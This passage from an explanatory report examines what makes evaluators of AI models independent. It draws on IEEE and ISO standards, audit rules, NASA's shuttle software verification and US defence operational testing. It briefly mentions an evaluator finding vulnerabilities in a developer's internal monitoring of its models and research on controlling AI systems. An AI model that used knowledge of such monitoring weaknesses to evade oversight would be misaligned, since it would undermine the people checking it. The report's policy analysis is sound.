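Developers usually know how to get the best performance from their own models, so their scores can be a better guide to what a model can do than outsiders' scores. They can also find faults that no outsider could, because only the developer can search all of its training data for leaked test questions, examine the versions it abandoned or trace a failure back to a decision made during training. A rule that disregarded first-party evidence would lose this knowledge.

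Vendors also publish findings that are awkward for them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew OpenAI's support for a benchmark that the company had helped to create and that developers routinely used to promote their models. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct code. The faulty tests made models look worse than they were, so OpenAI had little to lose by reporting them. But the company also reported that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which cast doubt on high scores, including its own.

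False claims carry risks too. Outright fraud in benchmark results is rare, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, probably in part because anyone with access to a released model can check a public score. The discrepancy over Llama 4 came out almost immediately and embarrassed Meta. Regulators can also prosecute companies for false claims, and customers can sue.

These risks deter false statements much better than selective ones. DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond was accurate, and a vendor that reports only the highest of ten honest measurements is also reporting an accurate number. A competitor or a court can show that a number is wrong, but they can't show that a vendor left out less flattering results unless someone knows those results exist.

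## What makes an evaluator independent?

An outside evaluator can expose selective reporting only if it sees the results the vendor left out and is free to publish them. Being a separate company doesn't guarantee either access to those results or the freedom to publish them. Engineers, inspectors and accountants dealt with this problem long before AI, and they define independence as having several parts, so an evaluator may have one and lack another.

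### Three kinds of independence in engineering

IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, gives one of the most detailed definitions of independence. Its 2016 edition distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

Evaluators have technical independence if they did not build the system and form their own understanding of the problem it should solve. They should also use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developers, because a faulty tool could hide the same error from both groups. Someone evaluating an AI system would lose some technical independence by letting the developer's model grade the answers.

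Managerial independence requires a separate organisation to be responsible for the checking. It decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence requires someone outside the development organisation to control the budget for the checking, so that the developers cannot stop an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

The standard describes five forms of arrangement, which keep different kinds of independence.

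| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Kept | Weakened | Kept |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working alongside the developers | Weakened | Kept | Kept |
| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably not the builders | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
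| Embedded | The developer's staff, working alongside the builders | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The weaker forms of independence have practical advantages. Checkers in the integrated form attend the developers' reviews and can report a fault within days, but they may also absorb the developers' assumptions. Embedded checkers mainly make sure that the developers follow their own procedures.

"Embedded" has nearly the opposite meaning in AI. The "embedded evaluators" that several AI companies endorsed in September 2026 are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They would fit IEEE's integrated form if someone other than the developer controlled their budget. However, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it in this way, and has said that pooled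 or government funding would be better.

### Inspectors and auditors

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, concentrates on the organisation an inspector belongs to. Its 2012 edition defines three types.

- A type A body is independent of everyone involved. It cannot belong to an organisation that designs, makes, supplies, owns, uses or maintains the kind of item it inspects.
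- A type B body is a separate unit of such an organisation and inspects only for that organisation.
- A type C body also belongs to such an organisation but may inspect for outside customers. It need not be a separate unit, but the same person may not both make and inspect an item.

By analogy, a developer's in-house safety team could be type B at best. A company that sold its own AI models and tested other companies' models would be type C, even if its customers thought of it as an outside laboratory.

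Financial auditing has stricter rules about personal interests. US securities rules bar an audit firm, the people who work on an audit, and their spouses and dependants from owning any shares in the client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the firm from selling an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal audit and legal services. An audit firm that had designed the client's accounting system would be checking its own work. The firm could also earn more from these services than from the audit, which would give it a reason not to upset the client. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same logic to AI and argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

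An evaluator can be independent under one of these definitions but not another. Type A inspection bodies and financial auditors may both take fees from the companies they examine. Financial independence in IEEE's sense depends on who controls the budget, so an evaluator could meet all the rules on shares and services and still not be financially independent.

### Conditions that matter more for AI

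Evaluators of unreleased AI models usually work at the developer's invitation and often need its permission to discuss what they find. By contrast, building inspectors and financial auditors often have a legal right to examine buildings and accounts, even if the owner objects.

An evaluator that designs its own tests still doesn't fully control the scope of its work if the developer decides which version of the model to provide. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for a version as close as possible to the one that will be released and another without safety filters. It discloses which versions it received and reports when its access was too limited to judge a risk. The developer still controls access, but readers can see where its choices limited the work.

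**Freedom to publish.** Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). This concern is reasonable, since an evaluator with deep access may learn about unreleased products or security weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but not to remove findings because they are unfavourable.

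That line may be hard to apply. A finding that a company's safety monitoring fails is unfavourable, but the company could also call it commercially sensitive. SecureBio therefore states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Some agreements could go further and include an exit clause that lets a developer block the findings entirely but requires it to disclose publicly that the assessment took place.

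**Freedom from retaliation.** A developer can punish an evaluator for a harsh report by not inviting it back, which breaks no contract. This threat matters most to organisations whose work depends on early access. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, is less exposed. In a comment on the LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

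A company that voluntarily gives evaluators access, however generous, can usually withdraw it. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced the company to do it.

### Shared networks and shared views of risk

Evaluators could meet all of these conditions and still see AI much as the developers do. Kalkar and colleagues draw on work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. The two groups often know the same people and hold similar ideas about which dangers matter. This could produce a monoculture, in which evaluators examine the risks developers already take seriously and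 overlook others.

Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) also considers evaluators' funding and careers. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation, and found many ties to the AI industry and to charities linked with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. The chief executive of one member organisation, Guidelight, had previously worked at OpenAI as a policy and ethics adviser and at Longview Philanthropy, a funder.

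These ties could bias evaluators, but they do not show that anyone softened a finding. A shared outlook might make evaluators harsher, because someone who joined the field out of fear of AI catastrophe has a strong reason to report signs of one. In March 2026, the evaluator METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

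Few people understand the most capable models well, and many of them gained their expertise at the companies that build them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable, and that it is better to disclose and manage conflicts of interest.

The reply is more convincing about whether evaluators are lenient than about what they choose to examine. METR's findings show that people close to the industry can uncover faults in the areas they examine, but the findings can't show what those people never thought to examine, such as the effects of an AI hiring tool on disabled applicants. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover more of these everyday harms. They also have an interest in this change, since several of them work for evaluation organisations that would benefit from a broader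 market.

Including evaluators with a mixture of views would help more than searching for people without opinions. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have views about AI and ask only that those views not determine the findings in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) calls on each company to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree. This would work best if the organisations did not all come from the same circle.

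### Safeguards under discussion in 2026

The 2026 proposals borrow heavily from auditing. The simplest is a conflict register, a written record of the financial, professional and personal ties between an evaluator and the companies it examines. US audit firms already follow a similar process before accepting a client and every year afterwards. They must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence, discuss its possible effects and affirm that they are independent.

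A register does not remove a conflict, so other proposals limit what people with conflicts may do. Under recusal, a person with a stake in the outcome stays out of that evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who directly holds shares in the company or has an immediate family member who does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. For whole organisations, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter adds that frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or offer payment that depends on the findings.

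An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be kind to it now, and a compulsory cooling-off period weakens that reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a wait before evaluators join the developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, which would also stop a developer's former employee from auditing the company straight away. These waits may make it harder for evaluation organizations to recruit, particularly when they compete with AI companies for the same people.

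An evaluation group can rotate its staff after one or more reviews, before they grow too close to the people they examine. But the new staff then have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and a small group may not have enough people to do this.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, combines several of these ideas. SecureBio, which helped write it, groups the main requirements under sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, control over analysis, transparent methods and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio applies the standard by disclosing in every public report whether it received funding for the work. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment but refuses money that depends on the result.

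In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they examine, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Their donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister and then gets a lucrative job offer from that company while evaluating it.

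The Forum could close some of these gaps by asking for more disclosure and adding a cooling-off period. Family ties are harder to settle, and even the US audit rules treat a sibling's shares more leniently than a spouse's. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is more fundamental, because an evaluator's code of conduct cannot stop a developer from refusing to work with it again. Protection against that would have to come from a long contract, a legal right of access or a system in which the developer does not choose its evaluator.

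### Three arrangements compared

*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) places assessments on a range from internal review to adversarial outside audit, with each approach involving a tradeoff between access and credibility. The table applies the conditions above to typical cases of three common arrangements. A good contract could improve several of the answers.

| Condition | Commissioned tester under a confidentiality agreement | Government institute with voluntary access | Academic using the public product |
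|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff and methods | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Control of scope | No: the contract sets it | Partly: the developer chooses which versions to share | Partly: only the public version |
| Money from elsewhere | No | Yes | Usually, though some accept free credits |
| Freedom to publish | No | Partly: the access agreement may set limits | Yes |
| Safety from loss of access | No | No | Partly: the developer can close an account |
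| Distance from the developer's circle | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Of the three evaluators, the commissioned tester looks the least independent but may have the deepest access. Its report might be the most useful if its contract guaranteed publication.

A government institute is publicly funded and can often attract skilled staff, but without a legal right of access it must stay on reasonable terms with developers. Even when it is independent of the vendor, it answers to a government that may have a political stake in the result, as with CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek.

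Academics are the freest to publish, but a company may still suspend their accounts or threaten legal action because tests for dangerous behaviour can look like misuse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes proposals for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith within agreed limits. This would protect academics' access to the public product but would not give them access to anything else.

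### Independence and competence

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still be wrong. Suppose a university team tests the X-ray model from the hospital example and takes its list of tumours from old radiology reports. If those reports missed some tumours, the team will count the model's correct detections of them as false alarms. The hospital might then reject a good product, even though nobody influenced the result.

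Poor testing can also help the vendor. An evaluator who is not skilled at drawing out a model's abilities may miss a dangerous one and conclude that the model lacks it. A reader who checked only for conflicts of interest would find nothing wrong.

An expert laboratory that lacks independence can correctly measure accuracy on images that the vendor selected because they were easy. Its staff may know that the selection is unrepresentative but have no right to change it or mention it in public. More expertise would not help, because the contract prevents them from using the expertise they have.

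AI evaluation has problems with both independence and competence. The NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. In a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. But there are no agreed criteria yet for certifying an AI evaluator's skill, so it is easier for a buyer to ask who pays an evaluator than to find out whether the evaluator is competent.

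Kalkar and colleagues propose borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, in which an examiner analyses a sample whose correct answer the organisers already know. Where possible, the organisers would mix these samples into the evaluator's ordinary work without identifying them. Approval would cover only particular kinds of work, so an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

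## How does independent verification and validation work?

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) runs from a project's first requirements to its final tests, so the people doing it can see faults that a vendor might never publish. The method comes from weapons and spaceflight, where a software fault can kill people and engineers often get no second attempt.

### From missiles to the Space Shuttle

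The US armed forces used IV&V before NASA did. Brosius's *Software Validation Study* reported on work that the Air Force's missile organisation commissioned in the early 1970s from Autonetics, a division of the aerospace company North American Rockwell. The Navy used IV&V for Trident, its programme of submarines armed with nuclear missiles. One naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

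NASA adopted IV&V after the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a failed seal in a booster rocket, not software, but the accident led several bodies to review how NASA managed risk. In January 1988 a National Research Council panel reported that the organisations that designed and built the shuttle's components also did most of the checking. IBM, for example, both wrote the main flight software and carried out its "independent" verification and validation. The panel recommended moving responsibility for IV&V outside the shuttle programme. A congressional committee made a similar recommendation in March, and in May NASA expanded a contract with another company, Intermetrics, to do the checking.

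Within four years the shuttle programme office had cut the IV&V team from 40 people to 24 and planned to end the work by October 1992. Its managers argued that the software had matured, that the developers' own checks were good enough and that the money might be better spent elsewhere. NASA asked the National Research Council to review the decision. The council's new committee concluded that the shuttle's software process was not adequate without IV&V, and NASA kept IV&V. IBM and others objected that the evidence did not justify that conclusion for their own parts of the process.

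### Who pays for NASA's programme and who chooses the projects

NASA dates its agency-wide IV&V programme to 1993. The programme is based in West Virginia, belongs administratively to the Goddard Space Flight Center and takes guidance from NASA's safety office. In 2003 NASA began to pay for it from general overheads. NASA's *Mapping Our Progress* explains that this meant IV&V no longer drew directly on the budget of the programme it was checking.

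NASA's *SWE-141*, a software requirement with accompanying guidance, makes IV&V compulsory for human spaceflight, for projects costing more than $1 billion, for those carrying significant radioactive material, and for some smaller projects with a low tolerance for risk. NASA's chief of safety used to have the power to add other projects, but the current version gives it to the head of the directorate responsible for the mission, who also has to consider cost and schedule.

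The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014) found that NASA had identified 17 projects for IV&V in the 2014 financial year but could fund only 13. Running costs contributed to the shortfall. Of the $37.5 million the programme spent in 2013, $12.3 million went on facilities and administration. NASA had earlier paid $993,000 to replace the roof of a building it did not own.

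A project that qualifies but receives no central funding must now pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. Paying for it is better than having no check, but it could give the project back some of the financial influence that the 2003 change removed.

### The work, step by step

The team first decides which software deserves the most attention, based on how badly a fault could affect safety or the mission and how likely the software is to contain hidden faults. On the shuttle, Intermetrics covered 15 functions in 1988 but only six by 1992, mostly those that mattered during ascent and descent. The team then writes a plan, which it negotiates with the project.

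The depth of review also varies. Zelkowitz and Rus, in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, describe three levels of review for changes to the shuttle's software. The lightest covered the requirements, the risks and the effect on the rest of the system. A focused review added the code, the documentation, safety and some of the developer's tests, and a comprehensive review examined all the testing.

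Next, the team traces each selected requirement to the design, the code and the tests. If a requirement has no matching code, the builders have left something out, and code that matches no requirement may do something nobody intended. The team traces known hazards in the same way. If an engine could overheat, for example, it looks for a requirement to shut the engine down, code that does so and a test that simulates the overheating. It also checks whether the requirement itself is right.

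The team then analyses the design and code, using its own tools where possible, and focuses particularly on where different builders' work meets. IBM wrote the shuttle's primary software and Rockwell wrote the backup, so each company had reason to concentrate on its own part. Intermetrics reported four errors of the most serious class in the interaction between the two programs, including one that could have shut down all the main engines.

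Testing comes later, and the shuttle's IV&V team usually left it to the developer. The team examined the developer's tests and results and ran its own tests only in certain situations. This saved money, but it meant much of the raw evidence still came from the vendor. NASA's current rules require IV&V teams to check that the tests cover faults and unusual conditions as well as normal operation.

When the team finds a possible fault, it records the problem and grades its severity. The table shows the issues that the shuttle team logged between 1988 and mid-1999, using data from Zelkowitz and Rus.

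| Severity | Possible consequence | Closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of control, explosion or another serious hazard | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | Failure to achieve the mission's objectives | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Visible to the crew, but no threat to safety or the mission | 75 | 59 |
| 4 | Invisible to the crew, such as a minor breach of requirements | 239 | 141 |
| 5 | Programming standards, maintenance and similar matters | 120 | 117 |

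About 80 per cent of the issues fell into the two mildest classes. Some stayed open for more than nine years, often because NASA chose to leave a small fault alone until it had another reason to edit that part of the software, since any change to the code could introduce a new error.

The developer and the IV&V team could agree that an issue was not an error. Otherwise, a serious issue became a discrepancy report, which the developer had to track until the problem was fixed, and a minor one became a request for a change in a later release. Before a flight, the IV&V team reviewed all the reports and requests and certified that no safety issue remained open.

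### What the team can demand

An IV&V team can demand access to a supplier's work and responses to its findings. Under an older NASA handbook page, projects are responsible for ensuring that suppliers give the team access to their software and related documents. NASA's *SWE-179* requires the project manager to respond to the issues and risks that the team submits and track them until they are closed.

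The team's listed powers do not include stopping a launch. It reports to the project's managers, engineers and safety staff, and advises them at milestone reviews. On the shuttle, Intermetrics also took part in the board that made the final decisions on software changes. A refusal to certify the software would presumably have been awkward for NASA's managers, but they could issue a waiver, which accepted a known problem as a risk. The shuttle mission STS-52 flew with 50 waivers for its primary software. Three of them covered potentially life-threatening errors that NASA expected operating procedures or physical limits to prevent.

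### The fault that IV&V was not allowed to pursue

In May 1992 the crew of the shuttle Endeavour tried to reach and repair an Intelsat satellite. The Lambert targeting routine, the software that calculated the engine firings for the rendezvous, failed to settle on a result because it stored the shuttle's position and velocity more precisely than the limits it used in the calculation. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers worked around the problem by sending a suitable value from the ground.

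Intermetrics had already been looking for this type of fault. After an earlier report about arithmetic precision, it built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the primary software mixed numbers of different precision. But to save money, the shuttle programme office limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions. The office did not class the Lambert routine as safety-critical, so nobody investigated its precision problems in detail.

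The National Research Council thought Intermetrics might well have found the fault if it had been free to continue. It attributed the failure to the programme office's control over the team's budget and instructions, which meant Intermetrics could not appeal to a higher authority. By the council's own definitions, the team had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. Zelkowitz and Rus, who follow the IEEE standard, classify the arrangement as the modified form, which weakens managerial independence but preserves financial independence.

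IBM's software had passed all its preflight tests. The code passed verification because it met its written requirements, but those requirements specified the mismatched precision, so it would have failed a sound validation.

Intermetrics also had a conflict of interest because it supplied the compiler, the program that turned the flight software's code into machine instructions. When it checked the flight software, it was partly checking the output of its own product. It did report problems that required changes to the compiler, but a less scrupulous company might not have reported them.

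### Does IV&V find faults that developers miss?

The space shuttle provides the clearest evidence that independent verification and validation (IV&V) works. In its first four years, the IV&V team wrote or prompted 37 discrepancy reports, including 12 on severity 1 errors that the normal process had missed. IBM's own checks found about 98 per cent of errors before a new version's first release, but the remaining errors could still be dangerous, and some fell between the responsibilities of different companies.

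The number of accidents IV&V prevented is much harder to estimate. By 1993, eight severity 1 errors had remained in IBM's software during flights, but none had been triggered. Zelkowitz and Rus report that after IV&V began, only one severity 1 issue remained in the software during flight, in code that was not in use. But they had no comparable shuttle without IV&V, and the developers' own methods may have improved over the same period. NASA's IV&V facility also funded the study.

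The work cost $3.2 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the roughly $100 million that NASA spent on developing and checking the flight software, according to the National Research Council. Replacing Challenger cost about $2 billion. If that were the only loss to consider, IV&V would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of losing a shuttle by

$3.2 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.16 percentage points,

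or one in 625. Counting the lives of the crew would lower that threshold further. The committee found the spending clearly justified by the possible losses, but it also said that nobody could accurately calculate the risk of a software accident.

Other studies compared projects with and without IV&V. In *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), which NASA funded, two groups built software from the same requirements, and only one had an IV&V team. That group found errors earlier, removed them faster and produced more robust software. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, cite a similar comparison in which IV&V revealed errors one phase earlier and halved the effort of removing them. But with only one group on each side, the better result could have come from better programmers. Recording hundreds of faults doesn't rule this out, because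 they all come from the same two groups.

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory got the opposite result when it used IV&V on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar past projects. According to *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, IV&V improved neither the process nor the product. This comparison was also small, and the earlier projects may have differed in unmeasured ways. Still, it suggests that outsiders may add little when a capable team is building something familiar.

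Estimates of the cost are similarly uncertain. Arthur and Nance, who strongly favour IV&V, cite an estimate that it adds 10 to 18 per cent to development costs. They also cite a 1981 study in which projects that started IV&V at the requirements stage recovered 92 to 180 per cent of what they spent on it, because faults found early are cheaper to fix. If IV&V added 10 per cent to a budget, the net result would range from a 0.8 per cent increase to an 8 per cent saving. The shuttle's share was lower partly because its team checked only some of the software.

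There is good evidence that IV&V can find serious faults in large systems built by several organisations. The evidence that it saves money is much weaker, so a buyer should probably treat it as a cost worth paying when failure would be very expensive.

### What breaks for machine-learned systems

Most of the steps above require a written specification of what the software should do. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a tumour on an X-ray, so developers train a model on examples. The hospital can still set requirements for the whole product, such as the largest acceptable share of missed tumours, and an IV&V team can check those. But the team can't break them down into smaller rules and confirm that the model follows each one.

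The team can also no longer trace behaviour to lines of code. An engineer can read all the code that runs a trained model without learning why it missed a tumour, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There may be billions of weights, and no particular group of them corresponds neatly to the requirement about missed tumours.

A third problem is that model updates can be harder to check than shuttle software updates. An average shuttle release changed about 45,000 of the primary software's 450,000 lines, so the IV&V team could concentrate on those lines and their effects on the rest. Retraining can change every weight in a model, and fixing one error may create others in unrelated cases. Shuttle releases also took up to 28 months to build and validate, far longer than many AI developers take to replace a model.

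Suppose that an IV&V team wants to show by testing alone that a model makes a certain dangerous error less than once in 10,000 cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident, the team needs a number of cases large enough to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000.

The team would therefore need about 30,000 representative cases with no errors. After an update, the old results no longer strictly apply, and the team might have to start again.

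### What current guidance offers

International standards bodies are adapting verification and validation to AI. ISO/IEC 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2026), covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It reached the final-draft stage in February 2026, and sellers of standards still listed it as a draft in August.

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property. For the X-ray model, the property might be that small changes in an image never change the diagnosis. If x is an image and f(x) is the model's answer, an analyst would try to prove that

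f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where x′ is an altered image and ε is the largest change under consideration. This covers every possible alteration within the limit, which no amount of ordinary testing could do. A draft ISO/IEC standard on robustness, 24029-3, calls this kind of property stability. It does not make the answer correct, however, since a model can be perfectly stable and wrong. Such proofs also become much harder as models grow.

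Simulation lets the team create rare or dangerous conditions safely, but the results depend on how closely the simulation resembles reality. Evaluation measures performance on test cases and has the same selection and interpretation problems as vendors' benchmarks. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence testing of AI overview of testing AI systems* (2025), bases the choice of tests on the particular AI system's risks, which resembles the first step of NASA's method.

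The scope of 42119-3 also includes the ordinary software around a model, where traditional IV&V still works well. For example, a hospital's system could send every image from an unfamiliar type of scanner straight to a radiologist. An IV&V team could trace that rule to the code and test it even if nobody could explain the model's decisions.

These documents offer methods but do not ensure independence. The scope of 42119-3 covers any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a vendor could apply the methods without involving an outsider. NASA's IV&V requirement mandates independence, but its list of covered software, which includes automatically generated and open-source code, does not mention models learned from data.

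An IV&V team for a learned system would therefore have to adapt some of its work. It could trace the training data instead of the code, checking where the data came from, who labelled it and whether any test cases had leaked into it. It could also agree with the developer in advance which updates would need a full review and which only a fixed set of repeat tests. These checks would make the training process a larger part of the evidence, but the National Research Council warned against relying on process alone because a well-run process does not guarantee a good product.

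### Checking during development or at release

Most outside evaluations of AI models happen shortly before release, when the developer has already chosen the data and finished most of the training. An evaluator who finds a serious problem at that point can recommend a filter, a delay or more training, but these may be expensive or may not fully fix the problem. An IV&V team could have questioned the data before training began. It would also know about earlier versions and failed tests, which would make it harder for the developer to report results selectively.

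Long involvement with a project can weaken an IV&V team's independence. The National Research Council worried that the shuttle's IV&V staff had become part of the team and could be subject to the same peer pressure as everyone else. But the Air Force told the council that the further an IV&V team was from daily development work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

Having a separate evaluator check the system at release could compensate for some of the IV&V team's closeness to the builders. Doing both IV&V and a release evaluation in full would be slow and expensive for a frequently updated AI model, so a developer would probably have to reserve them for uses where a failure could do the most harm.

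## How does defence keep testing separate from the contractor?

The US Department of Defense gives the final test of a major weapon to a military agency that is separate from both the company that built it and the officials buying it. The agency tries the weapon in the field with ordinary troops, and a civilian official then tells Congress whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon worked. This is a second-party assessment because the testers work for the department, which is the buyer. It usually comes much later in a project than independent verification and validation.

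### From the contractor's tests to Congress

Suppose the Army orders a small drone that uses AI to find enemy vehicles. The contractor tests it first, using its own staff and choosing the images and flights itself. Government engineers then run developmental tests to check whether the drone meets its specification, such as a minimum range or detection rate. The contractor usually takes part, because the purpose of this stage is to find and fix faults.

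Operational tests come next, and each service has its own agency for them, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Armed Forces*) defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. Soldiers might fly the drone at night, after little sleep, while an opposing team jams its radio and hides vehicles under nets. A drone that met its full specification could still fail because soldiers couldn't read its screen in sunlight.

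In the last step, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the services' plans and results and reports on them. The abbreviation DOT&E refers to both the official and the office.

| Step | Who is in charge | Main question | Contractor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor testing | The company | Is the product ready to hand over? | Full control |
| Developmental testing | Government engineers | Does it meet the specification? | Usually takes part |
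| Operational testing | The service's test agency | Can typical troops use it effectively in combat? | Barred, with one exception |
| Report | DOT&E | Was the test adequate, and did the weapon pass? | None |

### The director's powers

Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. Supporters usually explain its origin by pointing to weapons that failed after poor testing. The best-known case is the M16 rifle. According to POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, the rifle reached troops in Vietnam without adequate tests and failed in combat.

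The director is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The President can remove the director but must tell Congress why. By law, the director and staff are independent of the department's buying officials. They can see any record in the department that the director considers necessary, send observers to any operational test, and take their views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The director may advise on developmental tests but cannot be responsible for them, which keeps the office from judging its own earlier work.

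A separate section of the U.S. Code bars any service from starting an operational test of a major programme until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. The director also decides how many drones the Army must buy for the test, so the programme cannot choose to test only two carefully prepared ones. A study based only on computer models, simulations or design documents does not count as an operational test.

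Afterwards the director reports whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must get exactly the same text as the Secretary of Defense, who can add comments but cannot edit it. The department may not decide to begin full-scale production until Congress has received the report.

These powers have limits. The law requires a report before full production but does not require a favourable one, so the department can still produce a weapon that did badly. It can also send a weapon into use before the report is ready, in which case the director must report as soon as practicable. The money for the test comes from the weapon's own budget, which is a weakness under the IEEE definition of financial independence, although the director can refuse to approve an underfunded test plan.

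### Keeping the contractor's staff out

The law also limits what contractors may do. No employee of the drone's contractor may help conduct the operational test. DOT&E may not hire someone to advise on the test if they helped develop, produce or test the drone for the military, unless the director finds in writing that they can be impartial. The department's inspector general reviews every such waiver. A company that worked on the drone may not have any role in setting the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating results, unless it worked only as a tester for the government.

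The ban on criteria is the one most relevant to AI, since developers often choose the benchmarks in their own system cards.

The ban on taking part exempts contractor employees who will help operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. This makes the test more realistic, because it includes the help that troops will have. But AI vendors often supply engineers to adjust their software for the customer. If the Army planned to take such engineers to war, they could also take part in the test, and a problem they fixed overnight might never appear in the results. The testers could reduce this risk by recording every intervention and counting it against the product.

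### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop any work the law did not require and to cut its staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined what followed.

The office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, before the order cut the number to 30, according to GAO figures reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025 (Military Times, 2026). Press reports at the time of the order gave a lower starting figure. For example, Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the whole staff at 94, including military personnel.

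The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary, so lack of staff does not explain every removal. GAO's published figures do not show how many programmes were removed for each reason.

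Even with a shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do. Dividing programmes by civilian staff gives

265 ÷ 106 = 2.5 before the cuts, and 173 ÷ 45 = 3.8 after them,

an increase of about half. This is only a rough guide, because the counts include administrative staff and leave out military personnel. It also leaves out the outside analysts whom DOT&E lost. The order ended contractor support, including work by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the department's test data. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to the data for about two months.

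The office's action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. The reorganisation also removed deputy directors who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals and gave their duties to more junior staff, who may find it harder to challenge the senior officers in charge of a weapon.

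GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity and raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. Much of the evidence came from the action officers, who have an interest in a larger office but are also best placed to know which tests they can no longer follow. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts, though such a case might take years to appear.

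### Fast-track programmes

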